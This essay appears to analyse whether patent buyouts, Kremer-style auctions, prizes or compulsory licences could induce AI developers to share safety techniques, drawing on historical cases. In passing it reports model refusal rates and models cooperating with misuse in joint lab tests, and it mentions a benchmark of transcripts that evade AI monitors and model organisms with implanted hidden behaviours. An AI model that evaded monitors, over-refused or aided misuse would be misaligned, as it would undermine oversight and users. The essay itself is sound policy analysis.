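# Could Patent Buyouts or Prizes Pay AI Developers to Share Safety Techniques?

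## Which safety techniques AI developers share and which they keep

A safety technique is a method for making an AI model behave as intended, testing whether it does, or monitoring it in use. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, invent many of these techniques, and each company decides which ones to publish. When a company keeps a useful technique to itself, its rivals go on releasing models without it. Similarly, in medicine, a drug could often help far more patients than its maker finds it profitable to serve. Governments and foundations have tried several ways of paying inventors to let others use their inventions, and some of those payments might also persuade AI developers to share. Whether they would depends on why inventors keep ideas to themselves and how much AI developers already publish.

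Ideas are what economists call non-rival goods, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without leaving less for anyone else. Two factories can follow the same recipe at the same time, for example. Society therefore gains most when everyone who could benefit from an idea has it, but the inventor usually does not. Once competitors can copy an invention, they can sell it for little more than it costs to make, so the inventor cannot charge enough to recover the cost of the research. Even an inventor who keeps copiers out collects only part of the benefit, because many customers would have paid more than the price and later researchers build on the idea for free. An invention's private value (what it is worth to its owner, mainly the profit from keeping others from using it) therefore tends to fall short of its social value (what it is worth to everyone, including the owner).

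With AI safety the shortfall has a further cause. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing through a period of rapid progress, in which a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out what all three have at stake. Each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The model holds safety effort fixed, but the same arithmetic applies to sharing safety techniques. Suppose, using invented figures, that each laboratory has $300 billion at stake, and one of them has a technique that would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point if the other two adopted it. Release is then worth $9 billion to the three together and $3 billion to the inventor. Neither figure includes the public's losses in a catastrophe. If release would cost the inventor $1 billion in lost competitive advantage, it has good reason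 to publish for free. If release would cost it $5 billion, it will keep the technique unless someone pays it more than $2 billion. Whatever the real sums, every payment scheme has to take account of how the inventor's own gain from release compares with its loss and with the gain to all three.

### Patents, secrets and the ways of paying for release

An inventor can limit others' use of an invention through patents, trade secrets and know-how. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, generally twenty years from the application, in return for describing it publicly. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. The owner can sue someone who steals it, but not a rival who works it out independently. Know-how is the unwritten or unpublished knowledge needed to make a described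 invention work. In AI, that might be the mix of training data, the settings that failed, or the order of the steps. A company can publish an accurate paper about a method and still withhold most of this knowledge.

Patents work well for drugs, since anyone can buy a rival's pill and analyse it, but badly for AI training methods. These run inside a company's own data centres, where a patent owner would struggle to detect copying, so secrecy and know-how probably protect them more than patents do. Even so, breakthroughs tend to spread informally between laboratories, according to a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, one of several insiders whose accounts appear in the essay *On closed-door AI safety research*.

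Payments to inventors differ mainly in their timing. Push funding is money that the payer hands over before the work is done, such as a grant. Pull funding is money that the payer promises in advance and pays only for a result. The particular mechanisms are these:

- In a patent buyout, a government or foundation purchases a patent and then lets anyone use the invention.
- Under a compulsory licence, a state permits others to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for a set royalty.
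- A licence pool gathers permissions from several patent owners and offers them to users through one administrator.
- An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that meets a stated specification, which the payer makes before the product is available.
- An inducement prize is a sum that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal.

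Buyouts, compulsory licences and pools usually depend on a patent. This limits their use when the valuable part of an invention is secret, because a state cannot license a method it does not know exists.

### Three kinds of safety technique

In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a training method called model spec midtraining. It teaches a model to understand its spec, a document that sets out how the model should behave, before alignment training. The researchers found that this improves how the model generalises from that later training. Publishing such work earns a developer credit with researchers and lets outsiders look for flaws. It may also help rivals improve their products, since a model that follows its instructions more faithfully is easier to sell. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) named this overlap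 between safety and commercial value as a reason companies might keep safety work to themselves. They pointed to training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique and made chatbots far more helpful.

Evaluations test whether a model behaves as intended or has dangerous abilities. One example is Petri, an open-source toolbox that Anthropic released in October 2025. An "auditor" model talks with the model under test in a range of simulated situations, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for deception, flattery, cooperation with harmful requests and similar faults. A developer gives up relatively little by publishing an evaluation, because the test is not its product. It can gain a lot, because customers and regulators have little reason to trust a safety score from a test that only the seller has seen. As Delaney and colleagues noted, companies have an incentive to design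 tests that their own models pass. But a rival or journalist can run a public test on the developer's own models and publicise a bad result, and the work of drawing out a model's full abilities for a test can teach others how to build more capable systems.

Monitoring and interpretability tools watch a model in use or examine its internal workings. In April 2026 Anthropic published introspection adapters, a technique that trains a language model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning, the additional training after the main run. Few customers notice work like this, but engineers do, and Delaney and colleagues thought it helped mainly with hiring. They considered interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish. Publishing defences against attackers is riskier, because a description of a defence also helps people who want to get round it. Anthropic has at times accepted that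 risk. Its SLEIGHT-Bench, from May 2026, is a collection of evasive transcripts that exploit blind spots in leading monitoring systems. Other developers can use it to repair their monitors, but in principle someone could also use it to evade them.

### What the laboratories publish

The most careful count of AI developers' published safety research is now two years old. Delaney and colleagues collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They took the papers from the companies' websites and a preprint server, and assigned each of the 80 to the one category that fitted it best.

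| Area of research | Papers | What the work tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Train models on human preferences, even where people struggle to judge the output |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand |
| Robustness | 10 | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Find dangerous abilities or tendencies |
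| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Detect and reduce a model's pursuit of resources or control |
| Honest AI | 3 | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately |
| Safety by design | 2 | Build systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs |
| Unlearning | 2 | Remove a model's ability to do certain dangerous tasks |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Create misbehaving models on purpose, to test remedies on them |
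| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Reduce risks from AI systems that interact |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Limit the harm a model can do even if its aims are wrong |

The paper counts cannot show what the companies withheld, so the reviewers also considered what each company stood to gain from each line of work in reputation, regulatory compliance and more useful products. Human feedback did well on all three, which is consistent with its having the most papers. The reviewers suspected that companies had done more robustness research than their ten papers suggested, since they have reason to hide their defences from attackers. The reviewers found few papers on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and saw no strong incentive for companies to write more. They concluded that these fields might progress slowly without money or effort from outside the companies.

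That forecast looks too pessimistic for two of the three fields, at least at Anthropic. In March 2026 the company released AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms (language models in which researchers had implanted hidden behaviours). A month later it published a study that found teams of AI agents more effective than single agents but less well aligned. It has also published on the control of untrusted models, where the review had found nothing. Its Alignment Science blog lists 19 articles for the first seven months of 2026. The forecast may have been wrong because Delaney and colleagues left out the values of staff and leadership, since they could not tell how those values would translate into research priorities. A funder who had paid Anthropic in 2024 to enter these fields might have paid for work the company would have done anyway.

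Other evidence points towards more secrecy, though most of it concerns AI research in general. In February 2024 Semafor reported that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported on new rules at Google DeepMind. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which excerpts the story, the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites a part of the same report that is more relevant to safety. Researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A six-month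 delay is much shorter than a patent term, but AI moves so fast that the delay may still use up much of a technique's useful life.

The evidence on safety work in particular is mostly testimony, and it conflicts. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects the best of it. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk, but acknowledged that colleagues might feel more pressure than Gao did. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it had become much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. At Anthropic, a senior researcher described staff as "generally very free to publish things" but said that teams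 weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. A late 2023 account from Anthropic described a policy of publishing safety research even when that hurt the business, with exceptions.

The essay uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding safety research for commercial reasons. A company might want to be the only one that corporate customers regard as safe, or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. It might also have found a technique that works but costs too much to use, and want to avoid being asked why it doesn't use it. There is little direct evidence of these motives in AI. The closest parallel comes from self-driving cars, where Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry in 2025 and found that companies guarded crash data because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. The essay's guess is that most unpublished safety research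 stays unpublished for more ordinary reasons, mainly that researchers lack time or the work seems too incremental for a paper. That seems right as a default, and it affects what a payment would have to do.

Broader surveys are consistent with the field becoming more closed, but they don't show how far this extends to safety. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), frontier laboratories are disclosing less. Publication is also very uneven. A Science article quoted by Roughly Daily found that more than half of the 317 AI start-ups that reached a valuation of $1 billion between 1998 and 2025 had never led a research paper. The few companies that publish safety papers are therefore unusually open.

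### Petri and the joint tests of 2025

Anthropic kept improving Petri after releasing it. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and better ways of stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested. The third version followed in May, when the company transferred the project to an independent non-profit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. By then, the UK government's AI Security Institute had made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic said the transfer would keep the tool independent of any laboratory, so that others would see its results as neutral. Giving away a test of this kind makes it more valuable to its inventor, so no buyout is needed.

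A new add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by running them with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in actual use. A developer has these for its own models, but an outside tester may not, so although the tool is free, it probably works better for the developer than for anyone else.

Anthropic had tried its auditing agents on a competitor's models before Petri came out. In the summer of 2025, it and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published the results on 27 August. Both companies first relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than OpenAI's reasoning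 models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more things up. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that in Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse.

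OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because each company knew its own models better and made only small adjustments to its tests. It credited Anthropic with scenarios that OpenAI had not thought to try, such as ones on whistleblowing. The companies exchanged access and findings, but each ran its own tools, and neither had to give the other a training method. Anthropic withdrew the special access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

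Cooperation has since resumed, with more companies involved. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Competition law forbids rivals to coordinate in ways that harm customers. American regulators were already sceptical of exempting AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an exemption.

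### Additionality

Developers release a good deal for free, so a payer has to consider additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the payment. If a foundation had offered $10 million for a tool like Petri in September 2025, it would have received Petri, which was released in October without any such payment. This corresponds to the case in the three-laboratory example where release costs the inventor $1 billion and earns it $3 billion. Payment is useful only when release costs the inventor more than the inventor gains but less than everyone gains in total.

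Outsiders can rarely tell why a developer has kept a technique private, and offering money makes it harder, because a laboratory that expects payment for its next evaluation tool has a reason to stop giving such tools away. Payment is safest for techniques that developers have a known reason to keep, and the price depends on the reason. If researchers lack the time to write up a method, a modest grant for documentation and code might be enough. If a training method gives its owner a commercial edge, the payment has to exceed the value of that edge, which only the owner knows. If a finding embarrasses its discoverer, money may do little, and a legal duty to disclose could work better. If a developer withholds a defence because attackers would study it, paying for publication could leave everyone worse off.

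## The French purchase of the daguerreotype and Kremer's patent auction

In the best-known patent buyout, France acquired the first practical method of photography in 1839 and made it free to use. By 1837 Louis Daguerre had found a way to fix the image from a camera obscura on a metal plate. According to the economist Michael Kremer's *Patent Buyouts* (1998), Daguerre offered detailed instructions to a single buyer for 200,000 francs, or to between 100 and 400 subscribers at 1,000 francs each, but found no takers. François Arago, an astronomer and member of the Chamber of Deputies, then took up his cause. Arago announced the discovery in January 1839 but, according to EBSCO's *Daguerre and Niépce Invent Daguerreotype Photography*, left out the details because Daguerre was still trying to sell them.

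That summer the state agreed to pay Daguerre 6,000 francs a year for life and Isidore Niépce, the son of Daguerre's late partner, 4,000 francs. Their widows would receive half. Daguerre got the larger share partly because he also gave up the secret of the Diorama, his popular show of painted scenes and changing light. The English text of the bill gives the inventors' first demand as 2,000,000 francs, probably a misprint for the 200,000 that Kremer reports. At 10,000 francs a year, paying even the smaller sum would have taken France twenty years.

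Kremer describes this as the purchase of a patent, but Daguerre almost certainly had no French patent to sell. In *Bill Presented to the Chamber of Deputies, France*, the interior minister, Duchatel, told the deputies, "No patent that can be taken out will protect their invention." Anyone who learned the process could use it, so it would either become everybody's property or stay secret for ever. The title page of *History and Practice of Photogenic Drawing*, the 1839 English translation of Daguerre's manual, likewise describes the pension as a recompense for "giving the secret". *Inventing Prizes* (2015), a history of innovation awards, puts "patent buyout" in quotation marks when it lists the case among the field's standard anecdotes. The process was patented in Britain, where Daguerre's agent applied shortly before France declared it free to the world on 19 August, so British photographers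 had to pay for a licence, as Family Tree's *Daguerrotype is a gift 'free to the world'* (2016) points out.

This makes the case more relevant to AI, where secrecy protects most training methods. Unlike with a patent, a buyer cannot judge a secret without learning it, and then has less reason to pay. The French solved this problem by relying on a trusted expert. Daguerre deposited written descriptions under seal before signing. A member of the Chamber, clearly Arago, who had already learned the method in confidence and tried it, certified that the descriptions were complete and correct. A funder could do much the same with an AI training method by having an independent laboratory reproduce it in confidence before paying.

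Photographers took up the free process quickly. Within months, translators had put Daguerre's instructions into a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the lenses and the chemistry. In England, William Fox Talbot patented a rival process in 1841 and charged high fees for it, and users abandoned it. About twenty years later, the daguerreotype gave way to a new method that, like Talbot's, made prints from negatives. Kremer takes the fate of Talbot's process as a warning that making one invention free can draw users away from a better one that still costs money. Nobody knows how fast photography would have spread without the purchase, but it could hardly have spread faster if only Daguerre and a few confidants had known the process.

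### South Carolina and the cotton gin

Eli Whitney did hold a patent on the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, but he gained little from it because any local carpenter or blacksmith could build a copy. According to the National Archives, a loophole in the Patent Act of 1793 kept Whitney's side from winning any suit until Congress changed the law in 1800. In a letter of 1799, reprinted in Olmsted's *Memoir of Eli Whitney, Esq*, Whitney's partner also reported that the jurymen at Augusta, Georgia, had agreed never to find in favour of Whitney's side.

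Whitney asked South Carolina for $100,000 for the rights in that state. In December 1801 the legislature voted him $50,000, with $20,000 payable at once and the rest in three yearly instalments. Whitney believed he could have made $200,000 to $300,000 through the courts, but he took the deal because it at least seemed certain. About a year later the state annulled the contract, stopped paying and sued to get its $20,000 back, arguing that the patent might be invalid and that the sellers had not met certain conditions. According to Kremer, the state also had Whitney arrested. The legislature of 1804 reversed the annulment.

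North Carolina and Tennessee paid Whitney by use instead. North Carolina taxed each saw in a cotton gin for five years and gave him the proceeds, which he considered his most generous deal relative to the size of the state's cotton crop. A sheriff could count the saws, but nobody outside an AI company can count how often it uses a particular training method, so payment by use would be much harder to arrange.

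Kremer concluded from the two cases that governments are more likely to cheat inventors than inventors are to sell governments useless patents. Two purchases are weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable, especially when the seller is giving up a secret. South Carolina could at least have returned Whitney's patent, whereas a laboratory cannot make a method secret again after publishing it. The laboratory would therefore probably want a third party to hold the money before it released anything.

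### How the auction works

France and South Carolina both settled the price by bargaining. Kremer wanted a method that left officials less discretion, since an official who can name any price may underpay the inventor or give in to lobbying. His idea was to get the price from companies that know the industry:

1. The patent's owner applies to sell and pays the cost of running the auction.
2. Other companies submit sealed bids for the patent.
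3. The government estimates the patent's private value from the bids, multiplies it by a fixed markup and offers the owner the result.
4. The owner accepts or refuses. An owner who refuses keeps the patent exactly as before.
5. If the owner accepts, the government makes a random draw. Usually it then puts the patent in the public domain, where anyone can use it. In a small share of cases it sells the patent to the highest bidder, who pays the amount of the second-highest bid.

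Occasionally selling a patent to the winning bidder gives companies a reason to bid what it is worth to them. If the government gave every patent away, bidders would never have to pay, so their bids would not show how much they valued the patents. Charging the winner the second-highest bid also helps. A company's own bid then determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it gains nothing by bidding less than the patent is worth to it and risks overpaying if it bids more.

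Kremer suggested calculating the offer from the third-highest bid, which a single reckless or dishonest bidder cannot easily change. In an invented example, the top three bids are $100 million, $90 million and $80 million, and in past auctions the highest bid was typically 1.25 times the third and close to the true private value. The government multiplies $80 million by 1.25 to get $100 million, then applies a markup of two and offers $200 million. If it sells one patent in ten, it has a one-in-ten chance of recovering $90 million, the second-highest bid.

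### The markup

The markup is meant to close the gap between private and social value. Kremer started from surveys of research spending, which suggested that society earns at least twice the return that the inventing company does. In one set of seventeen innovations, the average social return was 56 percent a year and the private return 25 percent. Those returns reflect monopoly prices, which leave some buyers without the product. Kremer estimated that the benefit lost in this way equals a quarter of the patent owner's profits and the buyers' gains combined. Making the patent free would recover that loss, raising the ratio of social to private value from 2 to 2 × 5/4 = 2.5.

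The last step adjusts the ratio for duplicated research. A study of patented innovations found that rivals imitated 60 percent of them within four years, at about two-thirds of the original cost. Kremer guessed from this that a quarter of research money is wasted on duplication. The other three-quarters would then produce all the benefit, so the ratio for original work is 2.5 × 4/3, or about 3.33. Most of his analysis uses the more cautious figure of two.

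The lower figure is better supported. The step to 2.5 assumes that people's willingness to pay for drugs rises in proportion to their income, which Kremer himself calls crude, and the step to 3.33 depends on his guess about duplication. All of these numbers are averages, so a single markup overpays for some inventions and underpays for others. That may be tolerable if most drugs have roughly similar ratios.

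A fixed markup probably doesn't suit safety techniques. In the earlier example, releasing a technique was worth $9 billion to the three laboratories combined. If keeping it exclusive is worth $5 billion to the inventor, and the bidders judge this correctly, a markup of two produces an offer of $10 billion, which is more than the three laboratories gain. If exclusivity is worth only $1 billion, the offer is $2 billion for something the inventor had good reason to publish for free. And if a technique makes models much safer but no easier to sell, its private value may be close to zero, in which case the offer would be too.

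The auction would therefore pay most for the techniques with the greatest commercial value, regardless of how much they improved safety. It would also encourage owners to increase that value before selling. Kremer points out that an owner who expects a markup will spend more on developing an invention first, because at a markup of two, every extra dollar of private value brings in two dollars. This extra development is mostly welcome for a drug, but for a safety technique it could mean paying a laboratory to make its models more capable.

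### When the owner knows more than the bidders

An owner usually knows more than any bidder about what a patent is worth. This can ruin an auction, because the owner will accept a low offer only when the patent is worth little. Kremer works through a simple case in which the private value is equally likely to fall anywhere between a low figure L and a high figure U. The bidders know this range, but only the owner knows the actual value.

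Let L be $100 million and U $300 million, and suppose at first that there is no markup. A bidder might start by offering the average, $200 million. But the owner would accept that only if the patent were worth less than $200 million, and such patents are worth $150 million on average. A bidder who sees this lowers the bid to $150 million, then by the same reasoning to $125 million, and so on down to $100 million. At that price the owner sells only if the patent has the lowest possible value.

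A markup stops the slide because the owner now receives more than the bid. Call the bid B and the markup M. The owner accepts if the value is below M × B, so the average value of the patents that change hands is halfway between L and M × B, or halfway between L and U if M × B is above U. Bidders bid that average. Solving for B gives L/(2 − M) until the offer reaches U, and (L + U)/2 from then on. With the figures above, the results are:

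| Markup | Bid | Government's offer | Chance that the owner sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million | Almost none |
| 1.2 | $125 million | $150 million | 25 percent |
| 1.4 | $167 million | $233 million | 67 percent |
| 1.5 | $200 million | $300 million | 100 percent |
| 2 | $200 million | $400 million | 100 percent |

At a markup of two, the offer is always L + U, which is at least the patent's highest possible value, so the owner always sells.

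This depends on the values being evenly spread, as Kremer acknowledges. Suppose instead that a technique has a 90 percent chance of being worth $10 million and a 10 percent chance of being worth $1 billion. Its average value is $109 million. The owner of a billion-dollar technique would refuse twice that, so bidders realise they can win only the $10 million kind, and they bid $10 million. The government then buys all the minor techniques and none of the important ones. To buy both, it would have to offer more than nine times the average value. Kremer thought this problem would be less severe for drugs because bidders can see the trial results, the number of patients and the competing treatments before they bid. AI research looks more like the lopsided case, though nobody has good data on it.

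### Inventions that need each other

Some inventions are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is available. Buying complements one at a time can cost almost twice what they are worth. In Kremer's example, two patents have a private value of 1 together but only 0.1 each alone, and social value is always twice private value. Once the first patent is free to all, the second raises the private value from 0.1 to 1, so bidders value it at 0.9. They value the first at about 0.9 too, because they expect the second to become free as well. If the government pays twice the bidders' valuation, it spends 1.8 on each patent, or 3.6 in total, for a pair with a social value of 2. Inventors would soon learn to split one invention into several patents.

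Kremer proposes that the government buy complementary patents only as a set, unless their owners cannot agree on a joint sale. In that case, the government picks one owner at random and offers to buy that owner's patents alone. An inventor who has sold one patent must wait before selling another that complements it.

Substitutes cause the opposite problem, because companies will bid less for the patent on one antidepressant if they expect a competing one to become free. Kremer would therefore let the owner of an older patent enter it in the same draw as the new one, so that both become free or both go to private buyers.

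### Collusion

The auction's greatest weakness is that an owner can pay bidders to bid too much. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million, the markup is two, and the government sells one patent in twenty. The owner recruits three accomplices, who each bid $150 million. The government's offer rises from $200 million to $300 million. The winning accomplice has to buy the patent only one time in twenty, and then overpays by $50 million, an average loss of $2.5 million. The owner can easily cover that loss from the extra $100 million.

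Kremer proposed several defences against collusion between patent owners and bidders. Basing the price on the third-highest bid would force an owner to recruit three companies instead of one to inflate it, and the government could reward anyone who informed on them. Bidders would have to declare any ties to the owner, and the owner could not buy the patent back. If the agency suspected a bidder of colluding, it could cut the markup and make that bidder buy the patent at the price it had bid. Over time, the agency could also keep a list of bidders whose purchases always lost money.

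Kremer also considered limits based on a drug's sales. The government might wait several years and cap the price at a multiple of annual revenue, though owners could inflate revenue by giving hospitals discounts on other products. In a more radical version, the owner is paid only if the draw sends the patent to a private buyer. The payment is then the lower of the bid and the drug's actual revenue, scaled up to offset the chance of receiving nothing. In the example above, the owner would have a one-in-twenty chance of receiving about $4 billion and would otherwise get nothing. Kremer expected owners to insure themselves against this risk. He also thought a little collusion would do little harm, since the government could lower the markup to compensate.

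A later paper, *Prizes and Patents* (Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2010), is more cautious. It models a government that cannot tell a valuable invention from a worthless one but can ask a competitor who can. If nobody can bribe the competitor, a prize works perfectly and the government does not need patents. If the inventor can pay unlimited bribes in secret, the competitor's report is useless, and the best policy is an ordinary patent of fixed length with no prize. If manipulation is possible but expensive, the best policy can combine a prize with a patent, and in the paper's worked example the patent gets shorter as manipulation gets more expensive.

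They applied this to Kremer's auction, which they considered open to manipulation through accomplices. But they also thought their harshest result might be too strong, because it implies that research subsidies should fail too, and some have worked. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* is more favorable to buyouts. In its model, the government uses sales to set the price, and buyouts are often worthwhile even though the inventor can manipulate those sales.

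No government or foundation appears to have run such an auction for a drug, so the evidence may be only theoretical. Kremer suggested that a foundation try it first and that the government then put up perhaps $100 million. Two decades later, *Using Value-Agnostic Incentives to Promote Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Madl 2019) still presented an auction-based buyout as a proposal. Under the proposal, companies that had received certain federal research subsidies would have to auction their patents before selling or exclusively licensing a drug, and the government could buy the patents at the second-highest bid. Madl saw the appeal as political, because bidders would set the price and officials would not have to say which diseases mattered most. The Mercatus Center has since discussed a buyout for semaglutide, the weight-loss and diabetes drug, also as something governments could do.

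### Kremer's conditions applied to AI safety

Kremer recommended his auction for drugs rather than for every industry, because patents protect drugs well, many companies can make them and few drugs depend on other patents. Drug trials also produce public data, and an approved drug needs little further work. AI safety techniques fit almost all of these criteria poorly.

An auction of a trade secret would have to reveal the secret to the bidders, and the losers would then know it as well as the winner. Patenting the method first avoids this, but a patent that its owner cannot enforce inside a rival's data centre has little private value, so the buyout price would be low even after the markup. American courts also reject patents on abstract ideas, which may rule out some methods that are mostly mathematics. Even a good patent leaves out know-how. Kremer showed that an inventor who can make a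 product far more cheaply than anyone else would keep charging the monopoly price after the patent enters the public domain. Similarly, a laboratory could sell the patent on a training method, keep the know-how and stay well ahead of its rivals.

Patenting is also slow. Patent offices generally publish an application eighteen months after filing, and a grant often takes two years or more. An applicant can ask for earlier publication, and the US office sells a faster track that aims for a decision within about a year, but even a year is a long time in this field. Petri went through three versions between October 2025 and May 2026. A patent office would normally not publish an application filed on the day of the first release until April 2027. If a technique lost half its value every year, about 35 percent would remain after eighteen months and 18 percent after two and a half years. Kremer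 proposed waiting several years so that bidders could see how well a drug sold, and a safety technique would lose most of its remaining value in that time.

Kremer also advised sticking to drugs that are easy to manufacture, and noted that fourteen companies made one common asthma medicine. Only a handful of companies could use a new training method in a leading model. If there were just three, as in the earlier example, the owner's two rivals would be the only bidders and there would be no third-highest bid. The companies could also trade favours, with a generous bid one year earning one in return the next. They already have working relationships: OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and both have worked with Google DeepMind on safety. Chari and colleagues found that a large enough reward for honest reporting can defeat this sort of unspoken arrangement, provided that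 the value of future favours is limited.

The random sale is a worse problem, though it is less serious for drugs because patients can still buy a drug after its patent goes to the highest bidder. A laboratory that won the patent on a safety technique could stop all the others from using it, including the one that invented it. A scheme meant to spread safety techniques would therefore occasionally take one away from a company whose models relied on it. The government could let everyone keep using the technique, but then the winner would have bought nothing, so nobody would bid seriously.

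Complementary patents are common even in medicine. Kremer wrote that a single patent usually protects a drug, but Madl counted nine American patents on sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug, in 2019. One company held them all, so a government could at least have made a single offer. But AI safety techniques tend to depend on techniques from other companies. Anthropic's model spec midtraining, for example, prepares a model for later alignment training, so its value to another laboratory depends on the quality of that laboratory's later training. A government that bought such methods separately would risk the double payment in Kremer's example, while buying them together would require rivals to agree on how to divide the money.

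Public data is the condition that a funder could do most to improve. Drugs go through trials in people before they reach the auction, and Syed argues in the Yale Law Journal that the trial data, more than the compound itself, drives the economics of the drug industry. AI developers have no comparable requirement to test their safety techniques. A developer can report that a method made its own model more honest, but a bidder would want to know whether it works on other models and keeps working as they become more capable. Free tools like Petri help with the testing, but someone still has to train one model with the method and another without it, then compare them. An independent laboratory could do that and, without revealing the method, publish results that would be useful even if no auction followed.

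Drugs also stay the same after approval, while safety techniques need constant upkeep. Anthropic was updating Petri within a few months of its release. An inventor who has been paid in full has little reason to continue that work. Kremer recognised this problem for drugs, since companies seldom look for new uses of a medicine that anyone can make. But he also noted that others kept improving the daguerreotype and the cotton gin after the inventors had sold them. Outsiders might also improve an open-source test, but they would find it harder to improve a training method that only a few companies have the computing power to try, so a buyer would probably have to pay for maintenance as well.

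For industries with too few bidders or weak patents, Kremer suggested dropping the auction. The government would instead set the payment by multiplying sales after the buyout by an estimate of what each unit is worth to its buyer. For AI, it would count the laboratories that adopt a technique and pay according to the harm prevented. But nobody has a reliable figure for that harm, and a laboratory friendly with the developer could adopt the technique in name only. The 1839 arrangement, in which an expert tests the method in confidence and the two sides negotiate a price, looks more workable, but it needs a willing seller. Daguerre had already tried and failed to sell his process privately, whereas a laboratory with a valuable training method can keep using it.

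## Compulsory licences for German chemical patents and for patented drugs

A compulsory licence does not require the patent owner's consent, and the owner keeps the patent. The main international rules are in TRIPS, a 1994 treaty that binds members of the World Trade Organization. Its Article 31 normally requires a company that wants a licence to try to agree terms with the owner first, but a state can waive this in an emergency or for public, non-commercial use. According to IPPT's *Article 31*, the owner must receive "adequate remuneration" that reflects the economic value of the licence, and can have a court or another independent body review both the licence and the payment.

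The treaty does not define "adequate", so each country sets its own royalties. The World Health Organization (2005) found that practice varied widely, even within countries. Malaysia, for example, set a royalty of 4 percent on HIV drugs. Canada used to grant drug licences almost automatically, typically for 4 percent of the competitor's sales price. It gave this up under American pressure in order to join the North American Free Trade Agreement, according to KEI, a group that campaigns for affordable medicines. TRIPS also required licensees to sell mainly in their own country, which did little to help countries without drug factories. NYU Law Global's *Research Guide on TRIPS and Compulsory Licensing* describes how WTO members returned to this problem in 2003.

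Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the US government can use any patented invention, or have a contractor use it, without the owner's permission. The owner cannot stop this but can sue for compensation, which a court sets. The threat of such use can be enough to lower a price. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary talked of buying generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer roughly halved the price. A separate "march-in" power lets federal agencies license inventions they helped fund. According to KEI's *Recent examples of compulsory licensing of patents* (2007), the health department used this power as leverage in 2001 to get an open licence on stem cell patents. In 2004 it refused to use the power against Abbott, which had raised the price of an HIV drug by 400 percent.

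Neither power would do much to spread AI safety techniques. Section 1498 covers only work for the government, so the government could use it to put a patented technique into a military system but not into a rival's public chatbot. March-in rights apply only to inventions made with federal money, and the leading laboratories pay for most of their own research.

### American firms and German chemistry

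The best evidence on compulsory licences comes from the First World War. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 allowed American firms to use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort, and a week before the armistice Congress amended it to confiscate all such patents. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American firms at below-market rates and kept the royalties. This was harsher on patent owners than a modern compulsory licence, under which they are paid.

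*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) examined whether the licences increased or reduced invention by Americans. The study used 128,953 US patents granted between 1875 and 1939 in 19 classes of chemicals, which the patent office divides into 7,248 narrow subclasses. American firms had taken licences in 336 of these. Moser and Voena compared the change in American patenting in those 336 subclasses with the change in the rest. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole industry equally, such as better chemistry teaching.

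After 1918, American inventors obtained 0.151 more patents a year in each licensed subclass than the comparison predicted. This was an increase of about 24 percent relative to the average of 0.619 across all subclasses, though the two economists round it down to 20 percent in their summary. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase.

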